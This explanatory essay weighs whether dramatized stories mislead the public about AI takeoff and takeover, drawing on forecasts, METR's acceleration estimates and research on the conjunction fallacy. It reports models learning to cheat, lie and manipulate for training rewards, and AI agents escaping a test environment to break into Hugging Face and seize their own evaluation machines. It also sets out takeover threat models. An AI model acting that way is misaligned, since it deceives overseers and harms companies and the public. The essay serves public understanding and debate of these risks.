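# Should public explanations of AI takeoff avoid dramatized stories?

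## Takeoff and the ways it is explained to the public

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it will happen, how long it would last, and whether people would still be in charge at the end. Some of them try to explain the idea to people who have no training in AI and little means of checking what they hear, often with a story in which machines suddenly overtake humans. Critics say these stories frighten and mislead people, while defenders say most people can't imagine the danger at all without a story.

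Much of the disagreement comes from imprecise language. Someone who complains about "takeover stories" may be objecting to a prediction, to the way it is told, or to a claim the storyteller never made.

### Takeoff, fast and slow

Takeoff speed usually means the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the mental work a person can, to superintelligence. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

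The reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can now do some of the research that improves AI, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments. Better AI speeds up this research, which produces better AI sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines this as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic adds that the technology isn't there yet and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

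The loop alone doesn't produce an explosion, though, because research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months. If the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty, so that each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, the next ones take 8.4 months, then 5.9, then 4.1. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, though some physical limit would stop them first. If the difficulty grows faster and each doubling takes 130% as long as the last, progress slows down even though AI is still helping to build AI. Hardware can also limit progress. Research uses computing power as well as thought, and if more of one is worth little without more of the other, a company with a million automated researchers would mostly have them waiting for the same chips. In 2026 two researchers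 at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a paper of simple models of this loop with seven other economists. They wanted to find out whether to expect an acceleration on top of five years of already rapid growth, as METR (2026) explained.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, finds the start and end points of Bostrom's definition vague, so she offers a thought experiment on the blog Planned Obsolescence instead. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, the answer is "not many more" for some months, while the loop of AI improving AI runs inside software, and then centuries' worth in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the loop also needs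 machines to take over the physical side of making AI, so it builds more gradually and outsiders see signs of it beforehand. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from stagnating.

*AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines a "hard" takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a "soft" takeoff as one that takes years or decades. The terms "fast" (days to months) and "slow" (years or more) make much the same distinction. Listeners who find "slow takeoff" reassuring have misunderstood the term, since even Cotra's slow takeoff makes the world unrecognizable within years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single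 year. By comparison, output growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

### Takeover is a further claim

Takeover means AI systems gaining control over human affairs against human wishes. Christiano defined it vividly in lectures in November 2026, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In his description, AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth the way humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

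The definition of takeoff doesn't imply that AI systems will take control. To conclude that, a person must also believe that the systems would try and that they would succeed, and Christiano gave a lecture on each belief. The argument that they would try starts with training. Developers reward models for high scores, the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches the models to cheat more cleverly. The argument that they would succeed rests on advantages in hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. A person could expect a six-month takeoff and reject both beliefs, or expect a slow takeoff and still think that people will gradually lose control.

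Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the events that people confuse when they ask how long we have. They include the arrival of a particular ability, AI taking over AI research without human involvement, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and human extinction. These events could be years apart, and some may never happen. The confusion extends beyond the public. An OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes observed that some people use "humanity no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

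### Argument, forecast, scenario, story

There are roughly four ways to tell a general audience about all this, and they shade into one another.

Cotra's post argues that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. The argument has no dates or characters, and a reader can examine whether a six-month lead would grow that much.

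A forecast states how likely an event is, or when someone expects it. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano saying that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, if nobody slows down. Readers can check a forecast later, but one alone doesn't settle much. If the year passes without superintelligence, that is the outcome Christiano thought more likely.

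A scenario sets out one possible course of events in order, with or without a stated probability. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Kokotajlo introduced it as highly uncertain and hoped it would "rhyme with reality". A dramatized story uses scenes, characters, a turning point and an ending. One example is the blogger Tim Urban's 2015 story about Turry, a handwriting machine that kills everyone.

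In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo draws a useful distinction between scenario forecasts and fiction. Years earlier, he had taken part in a workshop where people wrote short accounts of the future. Some wrote a timeline of dated events starting in the present. Others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, chatting with her AI husband. To Kokotajlo, the main difference is the writer's aim. He says most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, and he calls it dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly, whereas a scenario forecast is an honest attempt to guess what will happen.

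The team had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo says the rewriting changed how the story was told but not its content, which remained the team's best guess.

That may well be true, but it makes the distinction one of intention, and a reader can't see intentions. Two texts could match word for word, one a sincere guess and the other a thriller. A general audience has to go by what is on the page, and what is on the page can be more or less dramatic, whatever the writer had in mind. The features that push an account towards drama are these:

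- A machine as the central character. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that utopian and dystopian visions alike treat AI as akin to a separate species. A story almost has to, because it needs somebody to follow.
- A turning point. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, nevertheless expects no single moment at which humanity loses the ability to change course, and thinks that recursive self-improvement won't begin at a particular minute on a particular Tuesday. (Speaking of a "point of no return" is still handy shorthand, in Mowshowitz's view.)
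- Human motives. The machine resents its makers, or wants to be free. Christiano's account of why systems might seek control has no resentment in it, only high scores.
- Scene-by-scene detail: who was in the room, what the screen showed.
- A single ending. Kokotajlo describes the future as a branching tree, and *AI 2027* itself forks into two endings. Most stories don't.

An account can have one of these features or all five. Kokotajlo's team received an extreme example in a scenario contest they ran. In that entry, everything was normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a data center and took over. Kokotajlo marked it down as implausible.

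None of the five makes an account false. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Even a plain report of this has machines at its center, an escape, and plenty of action. The programmer Simon Willison called it "science fiction that happened", a phrase that appears in the show notes of Shapira (2026), *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*. By Christiano's account, the agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation, and the episode followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Those two differences matter a lot to an honest retelling, but a dramatist would be tempted to cut them.

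Explanations that don't tell a story can also mislead people. A straight line on a chart, for example, can leave them badly wrong about the future.

### How far informed people disagree

As of late 2026, people who follow AI takeoff closely disagree widely about it, so there is no agreed account against which to judge whether a story is misleading.

Much of the autumn's argument concerned METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to employees and to unreleased models' results. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The speed-up was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI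 to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that around 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the gain, and the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take an uncomfortable amount of METR's judgment on trust. In informal polls, employees, who mostly used the models as assistants, put their own productivity at up to 12 times normal, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Still, theorists had described this feedback loop for decades, and its speed has now been measured, though imprecisely. Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that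 a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Christiano's lectures open with the claim that there is a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Christiano thinks the chance of takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI in the quickest and easiest way they could. On the podcast, Christiano put the risk of losing control over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano acknowledges that any such number is someone's subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model of takeover or a set of past cases to count.

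Ramez Naam, a technology writer, looks at different data and sees no runaway loop. Forecasters have long relied on charts of how long a task AI can finish unaided, measured by the time it would take a human. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that these charts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research work. In figures Google and OpenAI released about their internal work, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustment for vague or impossible requests). Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings, so the claim about the trend matters more. From June to October, OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied, and the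 gap widened.

Naam's numbers and METR's can both be right. An assistant that reliably handles only sixteen-minute jobs might still speed up a laboratory a great deal if it does thousands of them a day. Naam's evidence bears more directly on the next step, where AI carries out whole research projects without people. There, the fast-takeoff case depends on abilities that the internal data don't yet show. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster-growing spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of it is due to AI.

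In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they think the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI's ability, will determine how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it, and they see a wide and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models from faster change in society, and suspects that better models will remove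 fewer of the barriers to that change than people assume.

An account of takeoff isn't misleading just because it is alarming. Christiano, who knows the field about as well as anyone, is alarmed himself. An account does mislead if it presents takeover as certain, which Christiano doesn't believe, or as the settled view of experts, which nobody could defend. It also misleads if it treats self-improving AI as pure fantasy, a view that by November 2026 not even Kapoor and colleagues would endorse. Between those limits, a communicator who presents only one side's view is choosing a side, and the audience ought to know that.

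### The case for avoiding stories, and its rival

The argument against dramatized stories is usually made in pieces, by people with different worries. Put together, it runs:

1. Dramatized stories of takeoff inflate people's belief in takeover beyond what the evidence supports, or teach them the wrong mechanism.
2. The stories frighten people in harmful ways, or displace concerns that deserve the attention more.
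3. Plainer explanation informs a general audience at least as well.
4. So people who explain takeoff to the public should avoid dramatized stories.

For premise 1, critics can cite the linguist Emily Bender, who traces the public's picture of AI to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", and to Isaac Asimov's stories. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that technologists who talk earnestly of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with such fictional worlds. On that view, a new story adds to a hundred years of earlier ones. Kokotajlo concedes part of the worry about inflated belief, acknowledging that some readers took *AI 2027* for a statement of what will happen, though most, in Kokotajlo's experience, did not.

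Premise 2 also has a history. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Future Shock* recounts that Timnit Gebru, Bender and two co-authors responded within days. They argued that the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" steered discussion towards imagined digital minds and away from existing harms, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Their claim that the letter diverted attention is separate from the claim that fear itself is harmful, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

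The conclusion depends most on premise 3, which gets the least attention. If stories teach nothing that plain prose doesn't, either of the first two premises is enough, since there is no reason to accept even a modest harm for no gain in understanding. If stories do teach something more, the conclusion doesn't follow even when both of the other premises are true, because the benefit has to be weighed against the harm. Drama is also a matter of degree, so the evidence might count against talking machines with grudges but not against a timeline with dates.

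The rival argument starts from the same concern for the audience:

1. Some well-informed people, for serious reasons, think takeover likely enough that the public ought to know about it.
2. Plain explanation leaves many people unable to picture the danger, so they believe in it less strongly than the evidence supports.
3. A communicator who knowingly leaves an audience in that state misleads it, just as one who exaggerates does.
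4. So communicators should not rule out vivid stories.

Kokotajlo told Sun that it would be silly for people who think we're headed off a cliff to keep quiet in case the bus driver accelerates. The driver stands for the AI companies, which Kokotajlo fears will quote *AI 2027* to raise money and excuse haste. The analogy works well against silence but is weaker as a defense of drama, because a passenger can warn of the cliff without describing the crash. The rival argument needs evidence for its second premise, that people who get the plain version don't take it in.

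Both sides appeal to calibrated belief, meaning belief as strong as the evidence supports. They disagree about whether the audience starts out overestimating or underestimating the risk. A gripping story could move someone who has never thought about takeover, and would put the chance at zero, closer to Christiano's estimate or to Naam's. The same story could push someone who already thinks takeover nearly certain, after absorbing forty years of killer-robot films, further from both.

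## Whether a detailed story makes takeover seem likelier than it is

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true but often more convincing. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and critics rely on it when they say that takeover stories lead people to overestimate the chance of a takeover.

The probability side is simple. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company loses control of one of its systems next year. The chance that it loses control and the system then hides on servers in Iceland can't be more than 10%, because every future with the Icelandic servers is also a future in which the company lost control. In symbols:

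P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B)

The last term is at most 1, so the product can't be larger than P(B). If there is a 10% chance of a runaway system, and such a system would end up in Iceland one time in five, the whole story has a 2% chance. Adding that the chief executive hears the news at a wedding improves the scene but lowers the probability further. The rule holds whether or not the events are related.

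### Linda, the flood and the forecasters

People often judge a detailed description likelier than a less detailed one that it entails, although it can't be. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

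Tversky and Kahneman explain the error by saying that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. To try to remove the error, they spelled out that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, but 57% of people still rated the feminist bank teller more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the ordinary version.

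Two of their other experiments come closer to a takeover scenario than the Linda problem does, because they asked for forecasts. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about disasters and other events in the following year. Half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The average answers (geometric means) were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California, even though the first category includes the second.

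That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. The other group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which was rated at 0.22% alone and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

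They think a plausible cause misleads people because they answer an easier question. When asked how likely it is that Russia will invade and diplomatic relations will break down, people think about how likely a breakdown would be if Russia did invade. That probability is fairly high, and it raises their estimate. A reader of a long story can make the same mistake at every scene. Each scene follows naturally from the last, so the whole story seems likely. But a chain of ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening.

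Adding a motive can also make an event seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman described Mr. P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked students to rank several possible findings by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% of a different group did. Adding the motive could only lower the probability, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason. A story that gives an AI a grudge may make takeover seem likelier in the same way.

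Some psychologists think these errors come from the wording. Someone who hears "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the plain version to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This can't explain the forecasters' answers. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

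The error doesn't show up everywhere. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) published their plan in advance and then repeated a later version of the Linda study with 1,032 people online. They asked how many out of 100 people like Linda fit a given description. People asked about bank tellers said 10 on average, while those asked about bank tellers and feminists said 19. Rewording "and" to make it less ambiguous made almost no difference. But the error disappeared with James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. People guessed that 18 out of 100 men like James were Republicans and that 15 were Republicans and artists, so these estimates were in the correct order.

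So not every added detail raises every reader's estimate. The replication also used only personality sketches. The evidence above on forecasts dates from 1982 and comes from questions whose average answers were all under 4%.

### Picturing the event

Imagining the events in a story might also be enough to raise people's estimates of how likely they are. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Asking some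 students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference in either experiment.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people judged events more likely after imagining them. They also found that people who had imagined the benefits of cable television were more likely to ask for a free trial, and eventually to subscribe, than people who had received an information packet about it. The cable result is weaker evidence about belief in takeover, because customers choose whether to subscribe, and imagining the benefits may simply have made cable more attractive.

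Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the idea that people judge an event likelier when it comes to mind more easily. Part of the research behind this idea now looks weak. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) examines studies of whether the ease of recalling something affects people's judgments. It argues that publication bias, the tendency to publish successful studies and leave failed ones unpublished, could explain all 200 of the significant results in a large review, and that the only registered replication fits this conclusion. Carroll's results could still be right for some other reason, but the samples were small and neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated.

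More recent work suggests vividness has a smaller role. According to Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), whether people believe an imagined event in their own future will happen depends largely on whether it fits what they know about their lives, such as their goals. How easily they can imagine the event is an additional influence. A general audience knows little about AI that a takeover story could fit or contradict. That might make vividness matter more, or it might make the story easy to dismiss. We can't tell which from research on how people imagine their own futures.

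### The films people have already seen

Most people have encountered dozens of fictional AIs before anyone explains takeoff to them. In *Existential Risks*, a 2002 survey of ways humanity could come to ruin, Bostrom says that if films, television and novels shaped our sense of which futures are realistic, we would overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories, because they would feel familiar. He calls this good-story bias. Hardly anyone makes films in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, because the plot would be too thin. Yet Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors.

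Bostrom presents the bias as a supposition and calls the psychology of risk perception a messy field. If he is right, correcting for the bias means believing less in exciting futures and more in boring ones. He says this could raise the estimate of total risk, because people dismiss boring dangers as far-fetched. In the same paper, he says it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and his list of possible disasters includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over.

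After correcting for good-story bias, a long war between robot armies and a human resistance should seem less likely. A takeover that nobody gets the chance to fight should seem more likely, as should a slow, undramatic one in which people hand over one decision after another. Critics can use the bias to argue against dramatic takeover stories, but it gives them no general reason to think takeover unlikely.

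Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, has a related complaint about "generalization from fictional evidence". LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines this as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction, and traces the phrase to a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky thinks people treat films as precedents, even though they don't take them for prophecy. Nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war. But when people hear about a proposal to build very capable AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war, as if it had once happened in another country. Fiction writers also have to choose what happens next, whereas an analyst can give one possibility 30% and another 20%, or admit to not knowing.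 So a discussion that begins with whether the future will be like *The Matrix* starts from one extremely detailed possibility that no evidence singled out, and other possibilities may never come up.

The complaint applies equally to comforting fiction. Someone who expects humans to beat the machines because they usually do in films has no better evidence than someone who expects a massacre because they saw one in a film. The complaint applies less well to *AI 2027*, which is an attempt to predict what will happen. The scenario is some evidence about the future because it shows what several informed people expect. It deserves as much weight as their judgment does, and the dialogue and White House scenes don't add to that weight.

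### Eight steps at 5% each

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has tried to estimate how unlikely such a story is. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he argues that the scenario relies more on narrative technique than on forecasting, and says it reminds him of the Linda problem. He complains that the team gave no probabilities for the many things that would have to happen for the scenario to come true. For instance, AI agents would have to become reliable, researchers to invent new forms of machine memory, politicians to make particular choices, the machines to have particular motives, and humans to put up no resistance.

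Marcus supposes that there are eight such conditions and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. For simplicity, he assumes that whether one comes true doesn't affect the others. Multiplying the chances gives 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. In the scenario's darker ending, AI has replaced humanity by 2035 and keeps some bioengineered humanlike creatures. Marcus concludes that the chance of this is indistinguishable from zero, and that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

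This conclusion about that exact ending is hard to dispute, but the number is much less secure, because it is so small mostly as a result of assuming independence. Suppose a bus is late at any given stop 5% of the time. Marcus's method puts the chance that it is late at all eight stops on its route at 4 in 100 billion, or about once in 70 million years for a bus that runs once a day. In reality, a bus that is late at the first stop is usually late at the second, so buses run late all the way fairly often.

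The steps in *AI 2027* are linked in much the same way, because each AI system helps to build the next. Suppose the first step still has a 5% chance, but each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05 × 0.5⁷, or about 1 in 2,560, which is still small but ten million times larger than Marcus's answer. If the later steps have a 90% chance each, it rises to 2.4%.

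Some steps are less closely linked than others. Being good at AI research doesn't give a machine the goal of taking over, so a sceptic could reasonably keep the step where it acquires that goal at 5% and raise only the other six to 50%, which gives about 1 in 25,600. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that an assumption Marcus made for convenience can change the result by a factor of millions.

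Marcus's figure also depends on the scenario's dates. He observes that if one step is late, every later step is late too, and that if one never happens, the scenario fails. Either would make *AI 2027* wrong as written, but a delay only postpones takeover. He also doubted whether AI would soon greatly help AI research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that something like this has now happened, whether or not on the scenario's schedule. Once a step has happened, its probability is no longer 5%, and if the steps are linked, the later ones become more likely too.

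### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky described the general problem nine years before Marcus's article and called it the "multiple-stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes the argument and answers it. Yudkowsky's main objection, as in the bus example, is that each stage needs a probability that takes all the earlier stages as given. He adds that even people who know this adjust too little, because imagining that four surprising things have happened changes their minds much less than seeing them happen would. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination, which listed six "stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive.

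Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and somebody divides it into eight stages. The stages then have to average about 92% each. A cautious person who gives each one 80%, which sounds generous, ends up at 17% overall. With enough stages, this caution can make any event look almost impossible, so a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding stages.

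Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance of reviving a frozen human body an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so. He conceded that it is hard to adjust them far enough, but defended the method because it makes people think through steps they would otherwise skip. Businesses use it to estimate how many potential customers will buy, and Kaufman said this works much better than guessing the total. He also pointed out that two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails.

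Kaufman is right that multiplying is valid. If the conditional probabilities are correct, the answer is correct by definition. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also reasoned through a chain of conditions and put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% or more. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, says in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this is much too low. Carlsmith's figure is more than a billion times larger than Marcus's, partly because Carlsmith estimated the chance of any kind of catastrophe, while Marcus estimated the chance of one particular ending.

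Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people forget there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so a step on the list may not be necessary. There may also be more than one route to takeover itself. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance that none of them happens would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of takeover. A person who heard only one of the ten stories could rightly doubt it and still badly underestimate the danger.

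Tversky and Kahneman also thought that judging by scenarios favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Takeover fits both descriptions, because it is a plan the machines must carry out from beginning to end and also a failure of human safeguards that could start almost anywhere. A storyteller usually follows the machines' plan, so the audience sees one route to takeover clearly and the others hardly at all.

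But adding up routes can be abused in the same way as multiplying stages. A worried person can keep listing routes, just as a sceptic can keep listing stages, and a hundred independent routes at 2% each would give a total of 87%. Routes to takeover are also unlikely to be independent, since most of them need AI systems that are very capable and willing to act against people. If all the routes would succeed or fail together, the total is only 2%.

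The multiple-stage reply therefore shows that Marcus's number is far too low for takeover in general, but it doesn't provide a better one. It also doesn't address his doubts about particular steps. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI improves partly by training on data that other copies of it produce. Marcus accepts that this has worked for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, but sees no way to do it for questions like what would happen in a drone war between India and Pakistan. That disagreement depends on facts about AI, so rules of probability can't settle it.

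### An unlikely story and an unlikely outcome

Almost any event is very improbable when described in full detail. If someone had written a story in 2025 that predicted the Hugging Face break-in, a critic could have assigned small probabilities to the company, the month and the target, and multiplied them to get a probability near zero. The chance that AI agents would escape from some company's test environment within a few years was much higher. Likewise, a person can, without contradiction, give *AI 2027* a one-in-a-million chance of happening as written and takeover a 10% chance.

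The experiments give good reason to think that readers find a particular story too likely, at least when it offers them plausible causes and motives, but they don't show that stories make readers find takeover itself too likely. When one group puts an earthquake flood at 3.1% and another puts all floods at 2.2%, the averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth. Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a reminder of how such a flood could happen. If the students who were asked only about floods had forgotten about earthquakes, their estimate may have been too low, and the more detailed question may have produced the better answer.

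Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. None of their experiments, or Carroll's, involved a story about AI. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* expecting its events to happen more or less in order has almost certainly been misled. To show that the story also made that reader think takeover is likelier than the evidence supports, critics would need some agreement on how likely it is, and informed people don't have that.

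## Whether stories teach the wrong picture of takeover

Critics complain that stories teach the wrong mechanism for takeover, which is a separate objection from saying they make it seem too likely. A person can have a sensible view of how likely takeover is and still be badly wrong about how it would happen. For example, someone who pictures armed robots marching down the street may see nothing to worry about in a data center full of programs cheating on a test.

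### What people already picture

The best-known surveys of how ordinary people imagine AI date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they describe past opinion. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in the UK. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% gave a plausible description and 25% mentioned robots. The researchers also showed people eight common ideas about AI's future. One, which they labelled "uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. It was already familiar to 44% of people, and 30% thought it likely to come true, while 16% thought it unlikely. The wording was milder than the label, since computers could become more powerful than people without rising up against anyone.

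Only 14 people in the survey mentioned fiction, which the researchers thought was too few to draw conclusions from. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) has better evidence on where people hear about AI. It reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, in which 40% said they had learned about AI from films or TV shows, slightly fewer than from social media (45%) or television reports (42%). One American wrote that AI always ends badly in science fiction, but a Brazilian's example of AI going wrong was the Boeing 737 Max, which had recently crashed twice. People who name films as a source haven't necessarily taken their beliefs about AI from them.

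In newer data, people seem more worried about what other people will do with AI than about AI turning against them. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 1,100 Germans rated 71 statements about what AI might do in the next ten years. "AI is misused by criminals" ranked second for how strongly people expected it and first for risk. AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare came next for risk. AI perceiving humans as a threat wasn't in the top three on either measure. If decades of films had taught Germans to fear a robot uprising most, that statement should have ranked higher.

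### Turry and her corrections

In Tim Urban's 2015 story, a start-up called Robotica builds Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that writes marketing notes in what looks like human handwriting. Its goal is to write as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it. When the engineers ask what would help, Turry asks for a bigger library of casual human language, and they connect it to the internet for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth starts choking, and humanity is extinct by the end of the day. Turry then turns the planet into paper, pens and copies of itself, and launches probes to continue the work elsewhere.

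Urban told the story in the second of two long posts about superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make such systems safe, thought the posts were probably among the most widely read introductions to the subject in years. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) agreed with most of Urban's claims but also listed many corrections, some of which bear directly on how takeover would work.

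Urban wrote that Turry began as a friendly AI and at some point turned unfriendly. Muehlhauser replied that, as researchers used those words, an AI can't go from one to the other. If it becomes dangerous once it is powerful, it was unfriendly all along but too weak to do harm. This matters in practice because someone who expects an AI to turn will watch for a change in its goals, and Turry's goal never changed. Urban made the same point much later in the post.

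He also wrote that an AI's motivation is whatever its programmers made it. Muehlhauser objected that most AI programs at the time had no goals. Siri, as far as he could tell, followed a long list of rules about what to answer. The claim now looks wrong for another reason as well, because, as Christiano's argument about training suggests, a model can learn something other than what its developers wanted. A reader who concludes from Turry that the danger is giving a machine a silly goal will think that choosing a better goal solves the problem.

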